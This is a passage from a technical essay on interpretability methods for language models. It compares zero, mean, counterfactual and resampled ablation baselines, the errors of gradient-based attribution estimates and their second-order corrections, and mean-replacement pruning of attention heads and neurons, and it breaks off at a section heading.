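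Li and Janson argue that the older baselines exaggerate the faults of the handmade circuits, because the replaced components feed misleading values into the remaining ones. This is plausible, since the people who built those circuits understood the mechanism in detail. But the optimal constants were trained together with the gates. They may also help any reasonable circuit by supplying information common to all the task's prompts, which would shrink the differences between circuits.

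The ranking can change even when the baseline stays the same. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* scored the same components with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which changes the backward-pass rules to follow the effects of patching more closely. Both methods multiply a gradient by the difference between a component's clean and corrupted outputs, but their scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36.

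The resulting circuits overlapped by 0.23 on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical). EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the gradient method altered the list of components more than changing the task did. Researchers who use the same model, prompts and baseline but different gradient methods could therefore disagree about which heads matter.

Both rankings may also be far from the one exact ablation would give. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared edge circuits of equal size and found that, in models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits from EAP-IG recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits from ACDC recovered 79–99%.

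### Which baseline favours which heads

Most of these disagreements make sense if we treat a head's output as the sum of three parts: its average over ordinary text, the shift from that average on a particular task's prompts, and the variation among those prompts.

Zero-ablation removes all three parts. Replacing a head's output with its mean over ordinary text keeps the first part, and using its mean over the task's own prompts keeps the first two. Counterfactual patching keeps the first two as well, along with anything in the third that the edit doesn't affect. The table shows the score a head should get if most of its useful output is in one part.

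| What the head mainly writes | Zero | Mean over ordinary text | Mean over task prompts | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same vector on all text | High | Low | Low | Low |
| A sign that the prompt belongs to the task | High | High | Low | Low |
| Details of the prompt that the edit leaves alone | High | High | High | Low |
| The detail that the edit changes | High | High | High | High |

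A head that carries the edited detail may move up the ranking even if its own score stays the same, because the others fall below it. Its score can also grow, since its output on the corrupted prompt often lies on the opposite side of the mean from its output on the original prompt. Heads 9.1 and 8.8 in the number experiment fit this description. The two arithmetic heads in Llama-3.1-8B probably would too, if the edit changed one of the numbers in the problem.

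Near-constant heads are harder to identify from published results, because few papers ablate the same head both ways. Head 31 in layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B and head 3 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are good candidates. Such a head can even rise in the ranking when the baseline changes from zero to the mean, if its constant part cancelled out its variable part under zero-ablation.

Heads 5.6 and 6.1 in GPT-2 small seem to recognise the task, or at least that the prompt contains a number. They would presumably score low when the baseline is a mean over prompts that all contain numbers, and higher when it is a mean over ordinary text. This is a prediction from the table, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not test.

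The ranking of previous-token heads in IOI depends heavily on the edit. In the John-and-Mary prompt, such a head records at "and" that the previous token was "John". In Wang and colleagues' circuit, later heads at the second "John" use this information to find the position after the first "John", and so detect that the name has occurred before.

Nanda's corrupted prompt changes only the second "John", which comes later, so the head's output at "and" contributes nothing to its counterfactual score. Zero-ablation removes that output, as does mean-ablation over prompts with many different names. Li and Janson's counterfactual prompts also replace the first name, which lets the output at "and" contribute to the score. The same head can therefore rank low in one study of IOI and higher in another, even though both methods are described as patching from a counterfactual prompt.

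When the corrupted prompt differs less from the clean one, patching misses more heads whose work doesn't depend on the difference. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the two prompts differ at only five token positions, and the paper points out that patching directly changes activations only there. Activations at later positions can still differ if information from those five tokens has reached them. A head that uses none of that information has the same output on both prompts, so patching leaves it unchanged even if it is essential.

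A researcher can check which description fits a head without running a separate ablation for every baseline. The check requires the head's outputs on ordinary text, the task's prompts and their corrupted versions, plus one gradient for each task prompt. Multiplying each part of the output by the gradient shows how much that part contributes to the score. If a head ranks high only because of its average output over ordinary text, its rank depends on using zero as the baseline. If most of its score comes from the difference between the two averages, a different reference dataset could raise or lower its rank.

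## When do gradient estimates miss the true effect of mean-ablation?

A gradient estimate can miss the true effect of mean-ablation because it assumes the wrong baseline or because the metric is nonlinear between the head's output and its mean output. Using the gate-gradient score to predict this effect risks both errors.

Let h be the head's output, m its mean, and g the gradient on the ordinary run. The gate gradient predicts an effect of −h · g. The true effect of mean-ablation is T = M(m) − M(h). The error of the prediction splits into two terms:

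−h · g − T = −m · g + [(m − h) · g − T].

The term −m · g, the estimated effect of deleting the head's mean output, is the baseline mismatch. The term in brackets is the curvature error, the gap between the linear estimate of mean-ablation's effect and the exact effect. A positive error means the estimate is too high.

### How the two errors combine

Suppose a head outputs a single number, h = 2, with a mean of m = 1. The metric has a slope of 1 at h, and c is its second derivative, so that

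M(u) = M(2) + (u − 2) + (c/2)(u − 2)².

The gate gradient predicts an effect of −2 and the mean-baseline formula predicts −1, whatever the value of c.

| Curvature c | True effect of mean-ablation | Baseline mismatch | Curvature error | Total error of the gate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| −2 | −2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

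When c is 1, the errors from the baseline mismatch and the curvature add up, and the gate gradient predicts four times the true effect. When c is −2, they cancel and the prediction is exactly right. Switching to the correct baseline would then make the estimate worse, because it would leave only the curvature error. Agreement between a gate-gradient score and exact mean-ablation is therefore weak evidence that the score uses the right baseline.

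Averaging the gradient along the whole path to zero gives a result that approaches the exact effect of zero-ablation, so the mismatch with mean-ablation remains. For c = −2, zero-ablation has an effect of −6 and mean-ablation has an effect of −2. This averaging only replaces −m · g with its exact counterpart, M(0) − M(m).

Subtracting the head's mean output m from its output h before multiplying by the gradient removes the baseline mismatch. Moving a constant from the head into the layer's bias also changes the mismatch, but it doesn't change the curvature error.

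### Why the metric curves

The curvature error depends first on how far the head's output h is from the baseline m. For a short step δ = m − h, the error is roughly −½ δ · Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the head's output. Doubling the step doubles the linear estimate but quadruples this error, so the error doubles as a share of the estimate.

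On average, a head's output is closer to its mean than to any other constant or random baseline. Let m be the head's mean output and V the average squared distance between its output and m. If the texts being scored come from the same distribution as the reference data, the average squared change in the output is V for mean-ablation, 2V for resample ablation and V + ‖m‖² for zero-ablation. Mean-ablation should therefore have the smallest absolute curvature error, provided the metric curves about equally in all directions. Its error relative to the true effect could still be large, since the effect tends to be smaller too.

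Layer normalisation is one source of the curvature. Before the model computes its logits, the final LayerNorm subtracts the residual stream's average entry and divides the result by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head changes that length, which rescales every other component's contribution.

For example, take a residual stream of two numbers, (8, 6), and a metric equal to ten times the first number divided by the vector's length. The length is 10, so the metric is 8. One head wrote (0, 6). Zeroing that head leaves (8, 0), and the metric rises to 10. The slope of the metric with respect to the second number is −0.48, so the linear estimate of the rise is 0.48 × 6 = 2.88, while the true rise is 2.

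If the head's mean is (0, 4), mean-ablation raises the metric by 0.94, and the linear estimate for that baseline is 0.96. The shorter step leaves almost no curvature error. But the gate gradient still predicts 2.88, about three times the true effect, and nearly all of that error comes from baseline mismatch.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this rescaling in real models. They took a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect raised the logit of the correct next token the most. Ablating the head shrank the scaling factor on 90.66% of those tokens with resample-ablation, 98.75% with mean-ablation and 100% with zero-ablation. They picked this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages may not be typical.

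Even a small change in scale matters, because it applies to the whole logit. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. If the ablation also scales up the remaining 9.5 by 2%, to 9.69, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

Later components can also compensate for an ablated head, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect. Wang and colleagues saw it in IOI, where backup heads take over when the main ones are missing, and McGrath and colleagues studied it in 2023 by ablating whole layers. Rushing and Nanda found it for individual heads in several model families on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, varied widely from token to token, and sometimes overshot, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to LayerNorm. Another part comes from neurons that normally erase some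 of what earlier components wrote and have less to erase once the head is gone.

Compensation doesn't always cause a gradient error, because the gradient already includes how later components respond to a small change. It misses any response that grows out of proportion to the change.

- **Proportional backup:** a second head adds 0.7(1 − x). The true effect of zero-ablation is −0.3, and the gradient estimate is also −0.3.
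- **Delayed backup:** the second head adds 0.7(1 − x)². The true effect is still −0.3, but the estimate is −1, because the backup has no slope until some damage has occurred.

If the mean lies halfway, at x = 0.5, the delayed backup gives a true mean-ablation effect of −0.325 and an estimate of −0.5. The estimate is again too large in magnitude, but by a smaller factor.

A method called GIM changes the gradient to remove a form of self-repair inside the softmax. Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching for single heads on 12 of 13 tasks. That makes sense, because the effect of an exact ablation includes any compensation by the rest of the model, and an estimate that excludes compensation is an estimate of a different quantity.

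### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

Zhang and Wang propose adding the leading part of the missing curvature, ½ δ · Hδ, to the linear estimate. For a head output of 768 numbers, H has about 590,000 entries, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product:

1. Compute the gradient g, and keep the record of the computation so that the software can differentiate g itself.
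2. Multiply g by the step δ, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the head's output. The result is Hδ.
4. Take half of δ · Hδ and add it to the linear estimate.

On GPT-2 small, the correction raised the time per prompt from 0.4 to 1.1 seconds. It lowered the median error for attention heads from 5.1% to 1.3%, and by 72–90% across four models. (These tests mostly replaced one token of the prompt with a random one and patched in the resulting activations.)

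A single second-order step can overshoot when the change is large. On IOI in Pythia-410M, it raised the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects from 22.3% to 47.5% of the range of true effects. Splitting the path into five shorter steps and correcting each reduced the error to 18.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same five-step method reduced the IOI error from 19.8% to 3.5%.

The appendix describes a shortcut that needs some care. It computes one Hessian-vector product for all the heads together and reads off each head's share. If every head's step enters that product, each share includes the interactions between that head and all the others:

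½ δᵢ · (Hᵢ₁δ₁ + Hᵢ₂δ₂ + …).

Only the Hᵢᵢ term is part of the effect of ablating head i alone. Keeping the heads separate takes more computation, but less than integrating along each head's path.

Estimates that average gradients along a head's own path must approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. Yet for the top five heads, the error on IOI in Pythia-410M was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with thirty-five, and the error on factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B was 40.6% with ten points. Either the metric's slope changes very sharply somewhere on the path, or the exact runs and the gradient runs differ in some detail of the intervention. I would trust these figures more for comparing methods than as absolute errors.

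Zhang and Wang use the same second derivative to flag estimates that may be unreliable. Their reliability score is

R = |δ · Hδ| / (2|g · δ|),

the size of the correction divided by the size of the linear estimate. A score near 1 means that curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

In a test on heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the rule R > 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The rule is therefore useful for choosing which heads to check exactly, but a flag alone doesn't justify dismissing a head's score.

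The reliability score R also can't reveal a baseline mismatch. In the table of made-up numbers, the metric with c = 0 is a straight line, so R is zero for the zero baseline. The gate gradient then predicts the effect of zero-ablation perfectly, but its prediction is twice the true effect of mean-ablation. The second-order correction has the same limitation. With the zero baseline and c = −2, it would change a correct prediction of the mean-ablation effect from −2 to −6.

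### The error comes from the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang attribute the error mainly to how the downstream network responds, and very little to the component itself. They tested this on MLP neurons by comparing the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the metric. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times the neuron's, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

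An attention head adds its output h to the residual stream. Because this addition is linear, any curvature in the metric as a function of h must come from later components.

A head's depth alone doesn't reliably show whether its estimate will be hard to correct. Heads in early layers have more network after them, which might make their estimates harder to correct. In GPT-2 small, the rate at which the curvature changes along the path fell from a median of 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, but Gemma-2-2B showed no such steady decline.

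### No baseline is always easier to linearize

Zhang and Wang also repeated their tests with zero as the baseline and with activations from other prompts. The zero condition appears to set each component's activation to zero, so for heads it compares the gate-gradient estimate with exact zero-ablation. The table gives median relative errors before and after the second-order correction.

| Model and task | Zero | Zero, corrected | Resampled | Resampled, corrected |
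|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 13.2% | 2.2% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 9.4% | 4.7% | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 19.2% | 4.1% | 17.0% | 3.5% |

Gradient estimates have a much larger relative error for zero-ablation than for resampling in GPT-2 small, a smaller one in Pythia-410M and about the same in Gemma-2-2B. The result for GPT-2 small may be due to step length. If its heads have large constant outputs, zero-ablation takes a long step by removing them, while resampling from another IOI prompt keeps whatever the prompts share. But step length can't fully explain the errors, because they are relative to the true effect, which also changes with the baseline.

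The study doesn't test mean-ablation, and its resampling results can't substitute for mean-ablation results. To second order, the average curvature error under resampling has an extra term, absent under mean-ablation, that depends on how much the head's output varies between prompts. If the metric curves upward in some directions and downward in others, this term may enlarge the error or offset part of it.

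Gradient estimates are also less accurate for the heads researchers usually care about than for the typical head, so a low median error doesn't rule out large errors at the top of the ranking. For Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, the median error over all heads was 7.4% when a random token replaced one in the prompt. For the five heads with the largest true effects, the average error was 51.7% of the range of true effects.

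### A head that dropped from seventh to twenty-seventh

Attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) of GPT-2 small, for example. Zhang and Wang ranked the model's 144 heads on 50 IOI prompts, using patches from prompts with the names swapped. L4H11 had a true effect of 0.765 and ranked seventh, but attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it twenty-seventh. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by that estimate would miss it.

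The second-order correction raised the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, still about half the true effect, and moved the head up to twelfth. The head's reliability score was (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32, above the threshold of 0.3, so a researcher using that rule would have known to check the head.

Baseline mismatch did not contribute to this error, because the estimate and the exact patch used the same replacement. Zhang and Wang suggest that attribution patching tends to underestimate the effect of heads with large outputs, for which the name swap causes a large change in output. They describe L4H11 as a duplicate-token head, although Wang and colleagues classified it as a previous-token head. If Wang and colleagues are right, saturated attention in the later heads that use its output may also have caused the estimate to miss part of its effect.

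The correction raised the overlap between the estimated and true top 20 heads from 95% to 100%, but it hardly changed the order of the full list. About 78% of all pairs of heads were in the same order as in the exact ranking, both before and after the correction. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the figure was only about 68%, again with almost no change. Most of the misordered pairs presumably involve heads with effects so small that their order hardly matters.

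### The closest test of linearized mean-patching

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* gives the most direct comparison between a gradient estimate and exact patching with a mean. Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, had to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA with the right symbol. The metric was the probability of the correct answer.

In that comparison, the estimated and exact effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a rank correlation of only 0.60. A few heads with very large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the remaining thousands are poorly ordered. The estimate also selected 95% of the 20 heads with the largest exact effects, 90% of the top 50, and 91% of the top 150. It was therefore good at finding the important heads and much worse at ranking the rest.

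This experiment is limited evidence about mean-ablation because it restored heads in corrupted runs, whereas mean-ablation damages a working run. It patched a head's clean mean into the final position of corrupted runs and took the gradient on those same runs, so it tests how well a gradient predicts the benefit of restoring a head.

Both methods use the clean mean as their baseline, so any disagreement between them comes from curvature. Each patch changed one head out of 5,120 at one position, so the steps were probably short compared with the residual stream. The estimates may be less accurate for a small model, or for patches at every position.

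Earlier evidence was less encouraging. In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching on the connections of a small model that completes Python documentation. A straight line fitted to the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The line's slope was 0.531, and they concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

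I don't think the slope of 0.531 and the R² of 0.27 show that the estimates are generally double the exact effects. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the estimates and the exact effects had nearly the same spread, and scatter is enough to produce the low slope. Some connections were clearly overestimated, including the outliers that Syed and colleagues examined. Both numbers come from one task in one small model, and they are for individual connections instead of whole head outputs.

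### Errors that repeat from prompt to prompt

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the errors often aren't random. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error on test prompts, and the same components tended to have errors in the same direction on a separate set of prompts. Averaging over more prompts therefore won't always remove the errors.

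Their method, Guided-AP, learns these errors from a few exact patches. To correct a component's average effect over a dataset, it measures the component's exact effect on some calibration prompts, averages the difference between that effect and the estimate, and adds the average to later estimates. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the average effects of attention heads by 75–79% in two Qwen models, although it had measurements for only 13–18% of the heads.

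The same correction raised the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to biased selection. Their procedure measures the components with the largest estimates on each calibration prompt, so it may measure a head mainly on prompts where its estimate is unusually large. The errors on those prompts may not represent the head's average error.

Checking only the top-ranked components causes a similar problem on a single prompt. Exact ablations of the top ten heads measure those heads' effects but don't show how far off the other estimates are. Errors on a single prompt often share a sign, so Guided-AP measures a small sample of components with both large and small estimates, then shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. This lowered the error for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check the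 largest estimates. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the largest estimates, the shift made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

All these patches came from a contrasting prompt, so Guided-AP has not been tested with a mean baseline. In principle, it could correct a gate gradient used as a proxy for mean-ablation. The average mismatch for each head is a fixed number, −m · E[g]. A few exact mean-ablations would help to estimate it, but it can be calculated directly from m and g, so the exact runs are better used to account for curvature.

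### A comparison nobody seems to have made

A limited search found no study that computes gate gradients, linearized mean-ablation, exact zero-ablation and exact mean-ablation on the same heads. Zhang and Wang cover the zero baseline. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* covers the mean baseline, but in the restoring direction. Li and Janson compare both exact ablations. *Thinking Sparks!* defines both for the same sets of heads, but it ablates each whole set at once and measures the effect on benchmark performance.

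The missing experiment would fill in four cells for every head and prompt:

| | Zero baseline | Mean baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | −h · g | (m − h) · g |
| Exact ablation | M(0) − M(h) | M(m) − M(h) |

The difference across the top row is the baseline mismatch, and the difference down the right-hand column is the curvature error. The difference across the bottom row is how much the exact ablations disagree. Comparing that difference with the one across the top row would show whether the gradient accurately estimates the effect of deleting the mean or misses damage that appears only when the output reaches zero.

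With 100 prompts and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the experiment would need 28,800 ablated runs, less than half the 72,000 in Zhang and Nanda's single sweep.

All four cells would have to use the same metric, token positions and reference data. The metric should be a logit difference or the loss, not KL divergence. The researchers would also need to say whether their software moved the value biases. They should publish signed results for each prompt, since averages of absolute values would hide cases where mismatch and curvature cancel.

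If the mismatch causes more of the error than curvature does for most heads, researchers could remove most of the error by subtracting a mean they need to compute only once. If curvature causes more of it, subtracting the mean would help little, and they would need second-order corrections or exact ablations for the heads they care about.

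## Which baseline suits pruning, and which suits circuit analysis?

For pruning, the baseline should match what replaces the head in the finished model. This is the zero vector if pruning just deletes the head, and the head's mean output if a bias stores that mean. Circuit analysis doesn't produce a finished model, so the researcher has to choose a baseline that fits their question about the head.

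### What the pruned model contains

An attention layer's output is the sum of its head outputs plus a bias, β. Deleting a head's weights takes its output h out of this sum, which is exactly what zero-ablation does. The gate-gradient score therefore has the right baseline for the kind of pruning Michel and colleagues did. The alternative is to delete the weights and add the head's mean output m to the bias:

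β′ = β + m.

The resulting model behaves as if the head were permanently mean-ablated.

Replacing a pruned head with its mean output leaves the model no larger or slower than deleting the head would. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) counts the weights in one head as four times the width of the residual stream times the head's internal width, which for GPT-2 small is 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights. The mean is a vector of 768 numbers, and GPT-2's attention layers already have a bias that can absorb it.

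A bias that replaces a pruned head adds the same vector at every token position, so it can only hold a mean pooled over positions. Scoring heads with a separate mean for each position therefore estimates the effect of a different change from the one pruning will make. Counterfactual patching can't describe a pruned model, because the head still has to run on the corrupted prompt to produce the replacement output.

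### Mean replacement pruning

In *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, Evci (2018) applied this idea to the units of small image classifiers. Like Mozer and Smolensky, Evci saw that a bias in the next layer can replace a unit with a constant output. If the output varies a little, moving its mean into the bias should still do less damage than zeroing the output.

Evci defines a unit's mean replacement penalty as the absolute change in the loss when the mean replaces its output, added up over a validation set. Measuring this exactly takes a forward pass for every unit, so Evci estimates it for each example by

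|(m − h) · g|,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's output. This is the mean-baseline score from earlier, applied to a single number instead of a head's output vector. The code subtracts the means during the forward pass and multiplies by the gradients during the backward pass.

In one test, Evci pruned a small network in four rounds while training it to recognise handwritten digits. The network shrank from 20,522 parameters to 4,019 and reached 98.42% test accuracy, the same as an unpruned run from the same random seed. This shows that the method can work, but digit recognition is an easy task, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform on large models.

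The method did worse on units with a tanh activation function, which flattens out near −1 and 1. Pruning these units raised the loss up to seven times as much as pruning units with ReLU. When Evci removed 40% or 50% of a layer, choosing the units with the smallest weights often did less damage than choosing them by the gradient score. Evci suggests that the mean is a poor replacement for a unit that is nearly always at one extreme or the other, because the unit is rarely near its mean. An attention head could have the same problem. If it writes a vector u on half of all texts and −u on the rest, its mean is the zero vector, so mean-ablation is no more natural than zero-ablation.

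### Bias compensation in FLAP

*Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied mean replacement to the LLaMA language models. Its method, FLAP, removes input channels, the individual numbers that a layer multiplies by its weight matrix. In attention layers, it removes them in groups of typically 128, which is the width of one LLaMA-7B head, so removing a group removes a head.

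As before, h = Wz, where z is the head's weighted average and W is its block of the output matrix. FLAP averages z over all calibration texts and token positions to get z̄, then adds Wz̄, the head's pooled mean output m, to the layer's bias.

To choose what to remove, FLAP gives each channel j the score

Sⱼ = Var(zⱼ) · ‖Wⱼ‖²,

where Wⱼ is the column of weights that multiplies zⱼ. If zⱼ is a distance δ from its mean, replacing it with the mean changes the layer's output by a vector of squared length δ²‖Wⱼ‖². The score is the average of this over the calibration texts. It is low for a channel that hardly varies, however large its constant value, because the bias can replace that value. FLAP then standardises the scores within each layer, since their sizes differ greatly between layers.

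An and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where the intact LLaMA-7B scored 12.62. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns more probability to the actual next token.

| Method | Perplexity, 20% pruned | Perplexity, 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda-sp | 22.12 | 366.43 |
| LLM-Pruner | 19.77 | 112.44 |
| LLM-Pruner with fine-tuning | 17.37 | 38.12 |
| FLAP, no fine-tuning | 14.62 | 31.80 |

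The paper's text gives slightly different figures for LLM-Pruner at 50%, 130.97 and 39.02, but the order is the same. An and colleagues think the added bias partly replaces fine-tuning. That is plausible, but FLAP also differs from the other methods in how it scores channels and how it divides the pruning between layers, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the mean.

### Successors, and what they leave out

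Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) take the same approach to vision models in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*. They rank MLP neurons by the variance of their activations, remove those with the lowest variance, and fold the removed neurons' mean activations into the next layer's bias. They don't prune attention heads. Unlike FLAP's, their ranking ignores the size of a neuron's outgoing weights, so it can remove a neuron whose small fluctuations have a large effect on the layer's output.

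Removing 20% of the MLP neurons from DeiT-Base, an image classifier, lowered its accuracy only from 81.7% to 80.9% without fine-tuning. Removing 55% lowered accuracy to 57.6%, but ten more passes through the training data brought it back to 80.7%.

Their comparison on DeiT-Small suggests that the choice of pruning method matters most when there is no retraining. After they removed half the MLP neurons, accuracy was 64.4% with their method, 52.4% with SNIP, a gradient-based method, and 4.1% when they kept the neurons with the largest weights. After fine-tuning, the figures were 78.6%, 77.3% and 76.6%. The gap may narrow partly because training can relearn a missing constant by adjusting a bias.

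Neither FLAP's score nor Berisha and colleagues' variance uses a gradient, so neither depends on whether the rest of the model makes any use of the variation. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) works out when this is safe. Suppose a constant c replaces a unit's output a, and the loss has the same curvature k on every example. To second order, the average change in the loss is

E[g(c − a)] + (k/2) E[(c − a)²].

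If the gradient g averages to zero, the best constant is the mean, and the cost of using it is

(k/2) Var(a) − Cov(a, g).

Ranking units by variance is correct only if the covariance term is zero. For example, with k = 1, removing a unit with variance 2 and no covariance raises the loss by 1. Removing a unit with variance 4 and covariance 1.5 raises the loss by only 0.5, because that unit tends to be more active where activity raises the loss. Ranking by variance would wrongly place the second unit above the first.

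The covariance term is the signed mean-ablation score described earlier, so variance-based pruning accounts for the curvature part of the loss change and ignores the gradient part. A signed gradient score does the reverse. Variance suits a well-trained model better because the average first-order effect in such a model is close to zero.

If the average gradient isn't zero, the constant that minimises the formula is E[a] − E[g]/k rather than the mean. A bias can hold this constant as easily as the mean. It can also hold the constant that Li and Janson find by gradient descent, so their optimal ablation could also be used for pruning. This takes more computation before deployment and no extra computation afterwards, but a constant fitted to one kind of text may not suit another.

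### Extracting a circuit as a working model

García-Carrasco and colleagues tried both zero and mean baselines in an experiment that combined pruning with circuit analysis. They wanted to cut GPT-2 small down to the parts it needs for a single task, such as completing "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" with "O".

Their procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards. It ablates one component, measures how much this increases the KL divergence between the current predictions and the original model's, and permanently deletes the component if the increase is below a threshold. Each decision takes account of everything already deleted, which a list of single-head scores can't do.

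At the same threshold, zero-ablation generally kept more components than mean-ablation. On the acronym task, zero-ablation could shrink the model by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed. With mean-ablation, the researchers kept two attention heads and all the MLP blocks. The resulting model was 33% smaller, not counting the embeddings, and got every validation example right. When they also pruned MLP blocks, the model was 66% smaller and its accuracy was 83.6%.

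García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the difference to later components, which are more likely to receive inputs outside their normal range under zero-ablation. They also found that zero-ablation agreed less well with circuits that earlier researchers had identified by hand. One reason they give is that zero-ablation keeps heads that play a supporting role, such as those that pass on information about token positions.

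Mean-ablation is clearly the better choice here for someone who wants a small model for one task, but it is less clear that the two surviving heads are the acronym circuit. All the prompts follow one template, so the means stored in the biases can still supply whatever the deleted heads wrote on every prompt, including any signal that an acronym is due.

The comparison with the hand-identified circuits fits this reading. With the MLP blocks left in place, the pruned models kept on average 57% of those circuits' heads for IOI, 37.5% for Greater-Than and 20% for acronyms. They kept few heads from outside the circuits, at most 6% on average. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that some of the missing heads contribute very little, and others may have looked important in earlier studies because those studies used a different baseline.

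Their Greater-Than results also show why accuracy alone is a risky test. When they zero-ablated both heads and MLP blocks, accuracy jumped to 100% at about half the model's original size. They suspect the pruned model answers "99" whatever the start year, which is always correct on this task.

### Choosing a baseline for circuit analysis

Counterfactual patching is the best choice for finding the heads that carry one specific detail. But it misses any head that does the same thing on both prompts, as it missed the two GPT-2 heads that seem to recognise a number. Researchers can partly avoid this by using several corrupted prompts that each change a different detail.

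Another objection, from Li and Janson, is that counterfactual patching, unlike the other three baselines, is only what they call partial ablation. The corrupted prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the head's output on it can still give the model useful information about the original. In the IOI pair, for instance, it could convey that the two people are John and Mary and that they went to a store.

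Counterfactual patching leaves in place the information that the two prompts share. This helps in finding the heads that tell John from Mary, because everything else is held fixed. But it makes the loss look too small when the aim is to measure how much the model loses without any information from the head. Even so, Li and Janson think that, where good pairs exist, counterfactual patching may be the best of the older methods at isolating lost information, because the shared words keep the replacement consistent with the rest of the model.

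Mean-ablation keeps a head's constant contribution. A single resampled run takes no more computation than a mean-ablated one, and the resampled run pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer. Some researchers still see mean-ablation only as a substitute for resampling that saves computation, because the mean may be an output the head never produces.

A stronger version of the objection compares mean-ablation with the average result over all possible replacements, which does take many runs to compute. Mean-ablation measures M(E[b]), the metric at the average replacement, whereas full resampling measures E[M(b)], the average of the metric. Suppose the replacement b is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and the metric is b². The mean replacement is 0, so mean-ablation gives 0, but every resampled run gives 1. A signed first-order estimate is the same for both, so only exact runs can show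 whether the difference matters for a given head.

*Thinking Sparks!* defends zero ablation, which critics call arbitrary. The study looks for heads that emerge when a model learns to reason about mathematics, and tests whether the model still performs well with a group of them switched off completely. Zero is by definition the right intervention for that test. The paper also argues that a suitable mean is hard to construct because the prompts vary in length, content and stage of reasoning. It accepts that mean or counterfactual ablation is often preferable for tightly controlled prompts.

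The paper's pilot experiment provides weaker support. Mean-ablating five "reasoning heads" cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AMC competition problems from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean-ablating five heads from the base model's circuit. The lack of a difference may be correct, since the two groups could carry equally useful information about the input. If they do, a baseline that separates them may be measuring differences in their constant outputs.

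In the main results, zeroing a group of heads associated with general-knowledge questions reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to zero on all four benchmarks. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the corresponding group lowered the AMC score only from 81.9 to 79.5 and raised the scores on two other mathematics tests. The smaller model's zero on every benchmark looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of a specific skill. Mean-ablating the same heads would help to show whether removing their average output caused the breakdown.

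Zero-ablation can also be justified when the aim is to list everything a model needs to produce a behaviour from scratch. Mean-ablation supplies the model with constants that the list then leaves out, as in the two-head acronym model. However, a list made with zero-ablation has to include the biases, which may hold some of the same constants.

Li and Janson instead ask how well the model could do without this component. Since they blame any avoidable damage on spoofing, they conclude that the fairest baseline is the constant that does the least damage. They concede that even this constant may mislead the model slightly, since any output may convey some information.

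This argument is sound if the aim is to measure how much information is lost. But a constant fitted to the task can reproduce part of the head's effect, and a researcher studying what the head contributes in the unablated model may still want to count that part.

Some circuit researchers conclude that the ablation determines the task. In IOI, if the ablation swaps John and Mary, the task is to choose between two known names. If it replaces them with three unrelated names, the task is to notice which name occurs twice. If it zeroes everything outside the circuit, the task is to produce the answer from scratch. On this view, two circuits found with different baselines need not contradict each other, but a reference to "the IOI circuit" is incomplete unless it specifies the ablation.

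A study can therefore search for a circuit with one definition of the task and test it with another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* selects components with corrupted prompts and tests them with zero-ablation, though its conclusions held when it used mean-ablation instead. A head chosen for the prompt-specific information it carries may pass or fail a zero-ablation test because of the part of its output that is constant across prompts.

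### A procedure for checking a ranking
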